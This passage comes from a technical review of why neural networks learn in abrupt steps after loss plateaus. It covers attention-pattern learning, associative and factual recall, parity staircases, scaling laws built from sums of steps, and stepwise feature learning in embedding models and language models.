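Doubling d makes the plateau 1.4 times as long in the toy model and 2.4 times as long in the larger transformer. Doubling T makes it twice as long in the toy model and 1.7 times as long in the larger transformer. Adam shortened the plateau by a factor of almost 100 on the hardest versions of the task.

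The power of T also depends on how the network can recognize the relevant token. When that token stayed at the same position for a whole run, the power fell from 0.58 to 0.29, whether or not the token carried its marker. Finding a fixed position was evidently easier for the network than learning to use the marker.

### Recall needs two attention patterns

In associative recall, the network reads a list of pairs and then a query, and has to return the query's partner. For example, after the pairs A–C, F–B and D–G, the correct answer to the query F is B. The pairing changes with every sequence, so the network cannot memorize it. Transformers usually solve the task with two attention patterns in successive layers. One attaches the first item of each pair to the second, and the other finds the first item that matches the query. Together they form an induction head, a circuit that also appears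 in language models.

For four-layer transformers trained with Adam, the length of the plateau grew as the 0.79 power of the vocabulary size and the 2.25 power of the number of pairs. Doubling the vocabulary size therefore makes the plateau 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it 4.8 times as long.

Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the second exponent is so high because neither attention pattern is useful without the other, so each adds to it. They did not test this directly, but it is consistent with the loss dropping suddenly only once, although the network had two patterns to learn, and with both patterns sharpening at the same moment.

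*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses a reduced model to show how a loss plateau can end in a sudden drop. The model describes two attention layers by two numbers, the strength of attention to the previous token and the strength of matching. The loss is flat when both are near zero, drops sharply when both are of order 1, and is flat again at larger values. When training starts near zero, the loss therefore stays on one plateau, drops, and then levels off.

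*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which some past positions matter more than others, and finds that the heads learn the patterns in stages rather than all at once. It also warns that simplifying the analysis by freezing some of the parameters or treating each head separately hides the interaction between heads.

### How repetition shortens the wait

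If the relevant token appears B times in the sequence, it starts with B/T of the attention instead of 1/T. The plateau in the toy model becomes B times shorter, with a measured length proportional to B^(−0.99). In the two-layer transformer, the measured length was proportional to B^(−0.80).

Repetition across sequences works differently. Suppose that with probability p the relevant token is one particular vector, the same in every sequence where this happens. The plateau in the toy model then scales as

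T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With p = 0 this is the original T√d, and with p = 1 it does not depend on d. For d = 256, repeating the vector in 10 percent of sequences shortens the wait by a factor of 1.8. The model first learns the part of W that acts on the repeated vector. This raises the attention to the relevant token, which in turn speeds up learning of the rest of W. Correlated inputs gave a similar early speedup in Bardone and Goldt's networks. The advantage is temporary because only the unrepeated sequences carry information about the other directions, so the model learns those directions more slowly later on.

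In the recall task, Zucchet and colleagues tested every network on sequences without repetition. Showing the query several times in the context during training shortened the wait by up to a factor of four, and choosing the query more often from the same two tokens shortened it by up to a factor of two. One would expect this order from the fitted powers, because repetition within a context eases the search among pairs, and the wait rises steeply with the number of pairs. Repetition across sequences mostly acts like a smaller vocabulary.

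More repetition always made the training loss fall sooner, but large amounts led to overfitting. When a query appears at least twice in the context, the network can answer correctly by returning the most frequent value, without matching anything, but this shortcut fails on unrepeated sequences. Some of these networks improved on the test late in training, probably because their training data still contained a few unrepeated sequences.

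### Learning the average answer first

In Sahasrabudhe's task, each input string has K possible answers, and a selector picks out the right one. In every run, a four-layer transformer quickly learned to spread its predictions evenly over the K answers. Its loss then stayed at log K for hundreds or thousands of steps, while the model made no use of the selector, before falling to nearly zero.

K sets the height of this plateau but not its length. With a dataset of 10,000 examples, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36. With 20,000 examples, it lasted about 3,950 steps. From 3,000 to 36,000 examples, its length grew as D^1.19, where D is the size of the dataset. At 128 examples per step, the network needed about 19 passes through the smallest dataset and 31 through the largest. An exponent of 1 would have kept the number of passes constant, and Sahasrabudhe has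 no explanation for the higher exponent.

The network learned the strings together rather than one at a time. Halfway through the wait, it had not reached 80 percent accuracy on any of 200 sampled strings. At one and a half times the wait, it had reached that accuracy on 99 percent of them for K = 10 and 87 percent for K = 20. This suggests that all the strings depend on one shared mechanism for using the selector.

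Part of that mechanism forms before the loss drops. When Sahasrabudhe shuffled the selectors among the examples in a batch, the resulting rise in loss became detectable about halfway through the wait. Removing one attention head in the first layer during the drop raised the loss by 1.72 for K = 20, compared with 1.07 for the next most important head. For K = 10 the figures were 1.41 and 1.30, so the evidence for a single special head is weaker there. Removing the same head before the drop raised the loss by only about 0.02. The shuffling test shows that the network starts to use the selector early, but the removals don't establish that it uses this head to do so at that point.

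More noise was associated with longer waits on the plateau. As the learning rate rose from 0.0003 to 0.002, the wait grew from 2,100 to 7,550 steps, and at 0.005 the network never left the plateau. In Saad and Solla's networks, by contrast, a larger learning rate shortens the plateau. Sahasrabudhe attributes the longer waits to a saddle at the plateau, where the loss curves upwards steeply in some directions and downwards only slightly in others. In one measurement, the upward curvature was about 560 times the downward curvature. Random steps mostly move the network along the steep directions and disturb its slow movement along the shallow ones.

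The learning-rate test cannot isolate the effect of noise, because a higher rate also makes the average step larger and can make the network overshoot along the steep directions. The batch-size test is weaker evidence still, since the smallest batches needed the most data but the largest also needed more than medium ones. Nearly all these runs used a single random seed. The wait varies enough between seeds that chance could explain the 1.8-fold effect of batch size, though it is unlikely to explain the 3.6-fold effect of the learning rate.

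In a further test, one selector picked one of five groups of answers, and another picked one of the four answers in each group. A network that used only the first selector would have a loss of log 4, or 1.4, and one that used only the second would have a loss of log 5, or 1.6. The loss stayed at log 20, or 3.0, and then fell straight to nearly zero, so the two levels of structure in the data did not produce two plateaus.

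### Half-solved tasks and repeated outputs

During Sahasrabudhe's plateau, the network has already learned the list of possible answers. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found similar partial solutions in several algorithmic tasks. In their main task, the network reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16. It then writes out the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair, keeping only the remainder after division by 17.

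A transformer with one layer and one head, trained online, soon got the first output right, since this only requires copying. At the other positions it mostly repeated the same number. Within about 50 steps, about 80 percent of its outputs were identical to the output that followed. The internal vectors used to compute the outputs had also become almost parallel, with an average cosine of about 0.95, so they barely distinguished the positions.

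The repetition does not come from the training data. When the task was to write running totals, neighbouring numbers in the correct output always differed, yet the network still used only a few distinct numbers early in training. When the correct output was the first number repeated 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau, so repeating a number seems to be what these networks learn most easily.

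Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that fell on the correct inputs. It rose gradually from near zero to about 0.8, and much of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely moved.

They then changed the attention directly. Multiplying the attention on the correct inputs by 10 from the start made the network converge sooner and kept its internal vectors further apart. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. In another test, they took parts of a fully trained network, froze them and retrained the rest. The plateau disappeared when they kept the trained attention and embeddings (the vectors that stand for the tokens), but remained when they kept only the trained feedforward layer or only the trained embeddings. The bottleneck was thus how slowly the network learned attention, at least in this task.

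Gopalani and Hu leave open why transformers learn attention slowly in some tasks but not in others. Copying a sequence also requires each output to attend to a single input, but its plateau was very short, probably because attending to one input helps immediately when the task is to copy it. In the sum task, knowing one of the two numbers reduces the uncertainty about the answer by only 2 percent, so attending to either number helps little until the network also attends to the other. This resembles a leap of 2 in the theory of sparse targets.

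### Facts about invented people

In factual recall, unlike associative recall, the network retrieves the answer from its weights rather than from the sequence it is reading. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 44 million parameters on short biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. The biographies varied in wording, and the tests about each person used sentence patterns that the network had not seen for that person.

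The loss on the attributes fell in three phases. The network quickly learned how common each attribute value was, without linking any value to a person. The loss then plateaued at exactly the lowest value achievable from these frequencies alone. Finally, the network learned who had which attributes, and at the same time began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in the training data.

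The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. One possible reason is that the network has to see several biographies of a person before it can learn which facts belong to that person. With twice as many people, this takes twice as long. Another possible reason is that the network needs time to learn to attend to the name when it predicts an attribute. Until it does, the errors on the attributes send little useful gradient back to the name.

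To test the role of attention, Zucchet and colleagues saved copies of a network during training, then trained a new network from scratch but made it use the attention patterns of one of these copies. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new network learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated the plateau entirely. The new network had not seen any person more often than before, so a shortage of biographies cannot by itself explain the plateau. The number of people could still matter by making the right attention pattern harder to learn.

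Attention patterns from very early in training were worse than untrained ones. In the first phase, the network learned the easy part of the task by attending more to the words that indicate what kind of attribute comes next and less to the name, which slowed its learning of the hard part.

The plateau also depended on how often each person appeared. In one series of runs, the i-th person appeared with probability proportional to i^(−α), and the plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. With 64,000 people and α = 0.7, the most frequent person appears about 700 times as often as under equal frequencies, and the rarest about a third as often. The network can learn to look at names from the few people who appear most often, and this skill carries over to everyone else, but it then learns the rare people slowly. Training first on a subset of the people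 and then on the whole population avoided most of this trade-off and increased how much the network had learned by the end of training.

### A staircase with many attention patterns

Most of these tasks produce one long plateau. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues obtained a full staircase in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) by training the network on many patterns at once. The input was 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits was the parity of three input bits, with a different three for each output.

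The overall loss of a one-layer transformer had long plateaus and sharp drops. Baherwani and colleagues plotted the loss for each output separately and found that the network learned one output bit at each drop. During the drop they examined most closely, two attention heads went from spreading their attention nearly evenly to focusing on the three correct inputs. All the outputs were equally difficult, and the order and timing in which the network learned them changed with the random seed. The timing of each step therefore depended on the initial weights and the random examples, although the data determined what the steps were.

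Adding a bonus to the attention scores of the correct inputs made the network learn all the outputs smoothly and almost at once. With eight relevant inputs per output instead of three, an ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with the bonus finished in under 1,000.

The hardest outputs depended on about half of the inputs, the size for which there are the most possible subsets. With 16 inputs, there are 560 ways to choose three but 12,870 ways to choose eight. With 32 inputs, the networks almost never succeeded within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one input or on all of them. This departs from the leap theory, in which a parity of more coordinates takes longer to learn. The parity of all the inputs is probably easier because attention spread evenly over them gives the network the number of inputs that are 1, which determines the parity. A network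 that starts this way already has the right attention pattern.

Another experiment varied the length of the sequence while keeping the pattern simple. In a cellular automaton, each cell's next value depends on its own value and its two neighbours' values. The network had to work out from the sequence which of 256 rules applied. Each doubling of the row's width lengthened the plateau by a roughly constant factor, and at 512 cells no network made progress within 10,000 steps. With a bonus on the correct cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every width. Batches with wider rows also contained fewer sequences, which may have made the search for the pattern noisier but did not slow learning once the pattern was in place.

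The architecture also affects these waits. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a learned way of mixing positions that is the same for every input, learned the parity outputs about ten times faster than a transformer. It did worse than the transformer on the cellular automaton, probably because it had to learn the three-cell window separately for every position. More attention heads helped on both tasks, possibly because the heads search for patterns independently.

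### Changing the data to even out the steps

Repeating some of the data can shorten a plateau, as the biographies show. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, used repetition for a different purpose, to bring the later steps of a staircase closer to the earlier ones.

Their starting point was linear attention, where each drop corresponds to one direction of the input data. While a direction is still weak in the network, its strength v grows as

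dv/dt = λ²v²

where λ is the variance of the inputs along that direction. From a small starting value v₀, the wait is about 1/(λ²v₀), so a direction with half the variance takes four times as long. Raising its variance by 40 percent cuts its wait in half. One can do this by repeating the examples in which that direction is strong.

Gangavarapu and colleagues got the idea from sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer that computes each gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current weights. They proved that it makes the learning times of different directions more equal, but the guaranteed effect can be tiny. By their formulas, if two directions start at v₀ = 0.01 and the stronger one grows to 1, the ratio between their learning times is 4.008 for gradient descent and just over 4 for sharpness-aware minimization. Their simulations showed a clearer difference. Repeating the examples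 that the network learned late had a similar effect with ordinary gradient descent. The drops came at more even intervals, and the final test loss was lower.

They then applied the method to language models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 262,000 mathematics problems with solutions. They briefly trained a much smaller model on the same problems, then added a second copy of the roughly 38 percent that it was slow to learn to the training set. This raised accuracy on mathematics tests by up to 18 percent in relative terms. Repeating the same number of randomly chosen problems made little difference, and repeating easy ones reduced accuracy, so the gain did not come from training for longer.

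This control is good evidence that the choice of examples matters, but much weaker evidence about plateaus, because Gangavarapu and colleagues measured the language models' accuracy and not when the models acquired particular features. Hard problems could also be more useful for other reasons, such as resembling the test questions more closely.

The two kinds of repetition require different data. In the biographies, the plateau lasts until the network learns a skill that is the same for every person, so almost any subset works if it is not too small. In linear attention, each direction has its own plateau, and only examples that contain a late-learned direction can shorten the plateau for that direction.

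### Why the exponents do not transfer

The same question, what lengthens the plateau, has a different answer in each task.

| Task | What lengthens the plateau | Measured growth | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant token (two-layer transformer) | Token dimension, sequence length | d^1.29 T^0.80 | Number of layers |
| Associative recall | Vocabulary, number of pairs | Powers of 0.79 and 2.25 | – |
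| Choosing among K answers | Dataset size | D^1.19 | K |
| Biographies | Number of people | Nearly proportional | – |
| Parities of input bits | Number of inputs, intermediate sparsity | No fitted law | – |
| Cellular automaton | Width of the row | Roughly a power law | Number of rules |

Some of the differences arise because the quantities are not equivalent. The dimension d in the single-token task is the number of coordinates that the network has to map correctly, while the vocabulary in the recall task is a set of symbols that skip connections can largely pass along unchanged. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this is why the vocabulary has a lower exponent. Dataset size has no counterpart in tasks where every example is new.

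The number of parts that have to grow together also matters. Recall depends on two attention patterns and the single-token task on one, which may be why the exponent on sequence length is 2.25 for recall and at most about 1 for the single-token task.

Even within one task, the exponent depends on the training setup. In the single-token task, the exponent of T ranged from 0.29 to 1.07 across optimizers, architectures and ways of marking the token. In a separate comparison, Sahasrabudhe found that the exponent of dataset size was 1.70 for transformers, 1.62 for gated feedforward networks and 1.47 for recurrent networks, although the main transformer runs had given 1.19. Adding attention heads slightly lengthened the plateau in the single-token task, where the learning rate was the same for every architecture, but sped up learning in the parity and automaton tasks.

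Supplying the right attention pattern had a more consistent effect. It removed or greatly shortened the plateau in the sum task, the parities, the cellular automaton and the biographies. But attention is not the only possible cause of a plateau. The biography plateau also appeared in a recurrent network without attention, which still had to learn to carry information from the name to where it was needed.

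## How many separate steps add up to a smooth curve

The parity networks of Baherwani and colleagues had only 16 outputs to learn, few enough for each drop to show in the total loss. When a network learns thousands of features of very different strengths, its total loss can fall smoothly even if it learns each feature abruptly. This is one proposed explanation of neural scaling laws, in which a network's loss falls as a power of its training time, dataset size or number of parameters.

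### A sum of sharp drops

Suppose that feature i has strength i^(−β), and that the network learns it all at once at time i^β. The squared error then drops by the square of the strength, i^(−2β). By time t the network has learned about t^(1/β) features. The remaining loss is the sum of i^(−2β) over all the others, and replacing the sum with an integral gives

L(t) ≈ t^(1/β − 2) / (2β − 1)

For β = 1, the network learns one feature per unit of time, and the loss starts at 1.645.

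| Time | Remaining loss | Share of the loss removed by the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.645 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.395 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.284 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.221 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.095 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 1% |

The loss soon comes close to 1/t, although it falls only in jumps. Scaling laws are usually plotted on logarithmic axes, where later steps look both narrower and shorter. The time doubles between the first step and the second but grows by only 1 percent between the 100th and the 101st.

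The formula requires β to be above ½, because otherwise the many weak features together outweigh the few strong ones. With 10,000 features, learning the strongest 100 removes about 9 percent of the loss if β = 0.25 and more than 99 percent if β = 1.

### Many directions in one network

The illustration assumes that features do not affect one another, but all the neurons in a network respond to the same error. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved that online SGD can still produce such a sum. Their target has the same form as Nguyen and Barbier's teacher network, without the label noise:

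y = a₁σ(b₁·x) + … + a_Pσ(b_P·x)

The d inputs are again independent Gaussian variables, and the directions b_i are perpendicular unit vectors. The squares of the strengths a_i add up to 1. The function σ is even and has an information exponent p above 2, so each term on its own would cause a long plateau.

The student has m neurons. Each one applies σ to the input along its own direction and multiplies the result by the squared length of its weight vector. All the weight vectors start out very short. A neuron first turns towards one of the target's directions and grows only when it is nearly aligned, so it contributes almost nothing to the output during its search. The wait is proportional to

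1 / (η a_i ω^(p−2))

where η is the step size and ω is the neuron's initial overlap with b_i. Strong features generally come first, but a lucky initial overlap can put a slightly weaker one ahead.

Two effects keep the searches nearly independent. Short neurons barely change the output, so they hardly affect one another. Once a neuron has matched a direction, the term for that direction disappears from the error and no longer pulls the remaining neurons toward it. Ren and colleagues proved that the loss then stays, to within a small error, between two staircases with the same drops at almost the same times.

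If the strengths are proportional to i^(−β) with β above ½, the loss is, up to constants and logarithms,

L(t) ≈ (ηt / d^(p/2 − 1))^(1/β − 2) + m^(1 − 2β)

The power of t is the same as in the illustration, and a higher dimension stretches the time axis without changing it. The second term is the loss from features for which the student has no neurons. For β = 1, doubling the width halves this term.

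Choosing the step size to suit the length of the run changes the exponent. Because of SGD noise, the step has to be proportional to the strength of the weakest feature the network should learn. Feature i then takes about 1/a_i² examples, which grows as i^(2β). If each sample budget n has its own run with the largest suitable step, the final loss falls as n^(1/(2β) − 1), half the exponent of a single run. For β = 1, a hundred times as much data reduces the loss by a factor of 10 instead of 100. The slope is gentler because larger steps help short runs the most. The loss curve of a single run can therefore have a different exponent from a curve through the endpoints of many runs, even if the features are the same.

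Ren and colleagues ran simulations with d = 2,048, P = 1,024, β = 0.8 and a fourth-degree Hermite polynomial for σ. They trained students of several widths by gradient descent on the average loss. The loss first fell in steps, then declined smoothly, then levelled off at a floor set by the width. With computation measured as width times the number of training steps, the theory predicts that the lowest loss for a given amount of computation falls as the −1/3 power of that amount. The measured slope was slightly steeper, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the finite number of features.

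The proof requires d to be at least of order P²⁴ for the student to learn all P features, but the simulations used d = 2P. Their results suggest that features can remain nearly independent even when d is far smaller than the proof requires, although the simulations leave out the sampling noise of online SGD.

### Quanta and skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an earlier version of this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. In their model, a network's knowledge consists of indivisible pieces, called quanta, and networks learn the most frequently used quanta first. If the i-th quantum is useful in a share of examples proportional to i^(−(α+1)), a network that has learned the first n quanta has a remaining loss proportional to n^(−α).

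Further assumptions turn this into scaling laws. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls as N^(−α), where N is network size. If the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss falls as t^(−α/(α+1)), where t is training time. The same exponent applies to dataset size if each quantum needs a fixed number of relevant examples.

These exponents differ from those in the illustration because frequency and strength affect the loss differently. Halving a task's frequency doubles its wait and halves its effect on the loss. Halving a feature's strength also doubles its wait at a fixed step size, but quarters its effect on the loss. With drops proportional to i^(−2), the loss therefore falls as 1/t if strength sets the waits and as 1/√t if frequency does.

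Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 sparse parity problems at once. Each input had 100 random bits and a marker showing which problem to solve, and each answer depended on three of the bits. With α = 0.4, a batch of 20,000 examples contained about 6,900 examples of the most frequent problem and about one of the rarest. A network with one hidden layer learned each problem after a plateau, roughly in order of frequency, but the total loss fell smoothly, close to the predicted power law.

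The quantization model assumes sudden learning without deriving it from the way a network trains. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, connected the two with a simple model of the same task. Each skill has two weights, whose product u follows the two-weight equation at a speed proportional to the skill's frequency f_i:

du/dt = 2f_i u(s − u)

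The parity functions are built into the model, so it only learns how strongly to use each one. A real network also has to find the relevant bits. To account for this, Nam and colleagues slowed the model by a factor of 22, which they fitted to a network learning one skill. The adjusted model predicted when a two-layer network would begin to learn each of five skills. The network took longer than predicted to finish each one, because several neurons contributed to it at different speeds. In a transformer trained with α = 0.9, the wait for each skill grew with its rank i as i^1.9, as the model predicts.

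Nam and colleagues also say that for stages to be separate, each skill must rise from 5 to 95 percent in less time than the interval between its start and the next skill's start. If α = 0.6 and every product starts at a millionth of its target, only the first three skills meet this condition. To keep the first 100 separate, the products would have to start at about 10^(−160) of their targets. With ordinary starting weights, the later steps overlap as well as getting smaller.

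### Rare tasks in small networks

In these models, a rare task takes a long time to learn, but a network with enough capacity eventually learns it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that a small network may never learn some rare tasks, even if it could represent each one separately. They attribute this to gradient interference, in which updates for common tasks undo what the network has learned about rare ones.

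Huang and colleagues first studied 32 linear regression tasks that shared a hidden layer of N units. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task times the squared error it removes on that task. They proved that the best network keeps the N features with the highest utility. In a narrow network, minor features of common tasks can therefore use capacity that a rare task needs. Training for up to ten times longer did not improve the loss.

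Updates on the common tasks keep changing the shared weights as long as errors remain on those tasks. With one hidden unit and two tasks, the unit's alignment with the rare task shrinks by a factor of about e^(−2ηG) over G updates on the common task. At a learning rate of 0.001, a gap of 1,280 updates leaves about 8 percent of the alignment. A wider network can fit the common tasks more completely, which weakens their gradients and leaves room to learn the rare task.

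To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for a fixed number of steps and then added enough examples in one batch to keep the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each of these batches but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept more of it and built on it.

They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two artificial tasks into this text, using 100 random tokens as secret numbers. One task was to determine whether the first of two numbers was smaller than the second. The other was to add the two numbers and take the remainder after division by 100. The frequency of the tasks ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and they also solved examples that had not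 appeared in training.

Huang and colleagues also varied the spacing of the examples, inserting either one comparison example in every batch or larger groups every 10 to 100 batches. The total number of examples was the same, but long gaps led to a higher loss. This fits the idea that the models forget between groups. However, larger groups also mean fewer separate updates on the task, which could slow learning even without forgetting. The measurements between bursts in the regression networks are more direct evidence of forgetting, because they show alignment itself declining.

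The gradient measurements in the language models are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues compared the gradient from ordinary text with the gradient that would improve the comparison task, in the neurons most involved in it. The average cosine was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09, and almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model. Ordinary text therefore disturbs these neurons more in the small model. But a positive cosine means the update helps the task on average, so we can't conclude from the average alone that ordinary text erases what the model has learned about the task.

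If interference does prevent small networks from learning rare tasks, some steps never appear in their loss curves, rather than just appearing late. Huang and colleagues present this interference as one of several causes, along with large models' greater capacity and more efficient use of data.

### Telling steps from gradual learning

As these sums of steps show, the total loss can be smooth even when a network learns its features in separate steps. But a loss that follows a power law need not consist of steps. When Nam and colleagues replaced each pair of weights in their model with a single weight, every skill improved from the start, without a plateau, and the scaling laws kept the same exponents.

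The reason is that in both versions, progress on a skill depends only on its frequency multiplied by time. The total loss has the form

L(t) = Σ f_i F(f_i t),  with f_i ∝ i^(−(α+1))

where F is the loss on one skill. If we replace the sum with an integral and write i as z·t^(1/(α+1)), a factor of t^(−α/(α+1)) comes out of the integral. Whether F falls suddenly or gradually affects only the constant in front. Ren and colleagues similarly note that their exponent for tuned step sizes agrees with earlier results for linear models.

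A power law can even arise when the data contain none. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) attributes it to the softmax function and the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for language models. A softmax can put all its probability on one answer only if its scores grow without limit. If c is the overall size of the scores and the loss falls as 1/c, gradient flow gives

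dc/dt = 1/c²

so c grows as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3). A follow-up, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), found this growth late in the training of the Pythia language models, in the attention heads and not in the output layer. A sum of steps with β = 0.6 has the same exponent, as does the quantization model with α = 0.5, so the slope of the total loss can't tell these explanations apart.

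The loss on each task separately is more informative, especially early in training. When a skill has had a tenth of the training it needs to get halfway to its target, it has reached 7 percent of the target in the single-weight model. In the two-weight model, a product of the two weights that started at a millionth of its target has reached only four millionths at that stage. Detecting this difference requires frequent early checkpoints and enough test examples of each task.

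Repeated runs help separate real steps from noise, but averaging them can hide the steps, because the average falls smoothly if each run drops sharply at a different time. The spread of losses across runs is a better guide. Partway through the average's fall, most runs are close to either the old loss or the new one if learning is abrupt, but cluster in between if it is gradual.

Even single examples can be misleading, because one prediction may depend on several features. Michaud and colleagues examined the loss on individual tokens in Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several. They call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or many. They had no repeated runs with different seeds, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. They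 also acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation than many hidden steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which extends their model, suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel.

To look for quanta directly, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients in the smallest model. Many groups corresponded to a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered list. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with a predicted −1.08. This mildly supports a power law in how often the model uses its skills, but it does not test whether the model learned them suddenly.

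Another test is to change the task frequencies so that α rises from 0.5 to 1. Both the abrupt and the gradual version of Nam and colleagues' model predict that the exponent of time will go from −1/3 to −1/2. The softmax explanation predicts that it will stay at −1/3, provided that the correct answers remain nearly certain. If the exponent does change, the loss curves for separate tasks can show whether the network learned each task abruptly or gradually.

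## Evidence from networks trained on natural data

No one has a complete list of the features in photographs or ordinary text, so researchers cannot plot the loss on each feature, as they can with parity tasks. The clearest evidence of steps comes from models simple enough that researchers can calculate their features from statistics of the data. In larger language models, researchers look for moments when the loss, the attention heads and the model's abilities change at the same time.

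### Image embeddings gain dimensions in steps

Many vision networks learn from unlabeled images, which is called self-supervised learning. Such a network turns each image into a list of numbers called its embedding. Training makes the embeddings of two random crops of the same image similar, while keeping embeddings varied across the dataset.

Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, derived exact learning curves for a linear network trained with a simplified version of one such method, Barlow Twins. Let γ be the eigenvalue that measures how strongly the two crops share a direction, and let λ be how much of that direction the embeddings contain, from 0 to 1. Then

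dλ/dt = 8γλ(1 − λ)

This is the same kind of logistic equation as in the two-weight example, and a direction with half the eigenvalue takes about twice as long to appear. The loss is the sum of (1 − λ)² over the directions, so learning any one of them lowers it by 1, however weak the direction is. The network has only one layer of weights, but it starts near a saddle because the loss depends on products of embedding coordinates, and therefore of weights.

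A linear network trained on pairs of crops from 500 small photographs followed these curves closely. Simon and colleagues then trained ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, on the STL-10 photographs using Barlow Twins and two related methods, SimCLR and VICReg. With small starting weights and a small learning rate, the loss fell in steps, and the embeddings gained dimensions one after another.

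With ordinary settings, the steps are easier to see in the eigenvalues that measure how much the embeddings vary in each direction. During training, most eigenvalues were either still small or fully grown. If the network had learned all the directions gradually and together, the eigenvalues would have grown as a single group. Barlow Twins and VICReg seemed to learn a few directions at a time rather than one. Simon and colleagues did not immediately see steps with a fourth method, BYOL.

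The theory is better at explaining why steps occur than at predicting what a deep network will learn. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one image changes the output for another. The kernel at the start of training gave poor predictions for ResNets because the kernel changes as they learn. With the kernel measured after training, the theory accounted for a little over half of the space that the 50-dimensional embeddings spanned. This is well above chance, but it is not a forecast, since it requires a network that has already been trained. The hidden layers, which the theory does not cover, gained dimensions at the same times as the embeddings.

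### Word embeddings learn topics one after another

The word2vec algorithm gives each word a vector and adjusts the vectors so that words that often appear near each other have a large inner product. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified its loss by keeping only the leading terms near zero and giving every pair of words equal weight. Training then fits the inner products to a matrix that depends only on the text:

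M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j)

Here P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. The entry is 0 if the words appear near each other as often as they would by chance, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do.

When the embeddings start as small random vectors, the model learns the eigenvectors of M in order of their eigenvalues, from largest to smallest. It learns an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ after a time of about ln(λ/s₀²)/λ, where s₀ is the starting size of the embeddings along that eigenvector. The derivation holds in the limit of very small starting weights and drops terms that Karkada and colleagues expect to be negligible but have not rigorously proved to be so.

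The result was tested on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. The predicted curves matched training closely, even though the runs used small batches and ordinary starting weights. The strongest direction corresponded to biography, with names such as "david" and "scott" closest to it. The next two corresponded to government and geography. By the 100th direction, the nearest words no longer had an obvious topic in common.

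The original word2vec learned similar directions to the simplified model, and in a similar way, but its directions mixed slightly during training. On a test of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", the original scored 68.0 percent and the simplified model 65.1 percent, so the simplification kept most of what makes the embeddings useful.

Weighting word pairs equally keeps the steps cleanly separated. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that, in a simplified model of next-word prediction, a weighted version of the squared error can make the model learn all its directions simultaneously. So although the text determines which directions the model can learn, the loss function helps determine whether it learns them one after another.

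### Two abrupt changes in language models

The best-known abrupt change in language models is the formation of induction heads. These are the circuits behind associative recall, and they predict that a repeated token will be followed by the same token as before. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for these heads in 34 transformers at many points in training. They also measured how much context improved each model's predictions by comparing its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage.

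In models with more than one layer, the drop in loss from position 50 to position 500 grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of loss measured with the natural logarithm) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which normally cannot form induction heads, never gained much from context.

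The total loss was already falling before the window, so the change appears as a small bump where the loss falls faster, rather than as the end of a plateau. In large models, it came 1 to 2 percent of the way through training. Losses on single tokens showed more clearly what had changed. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the model became much better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the text. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first occurrence of "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously been followed by "Dursley".

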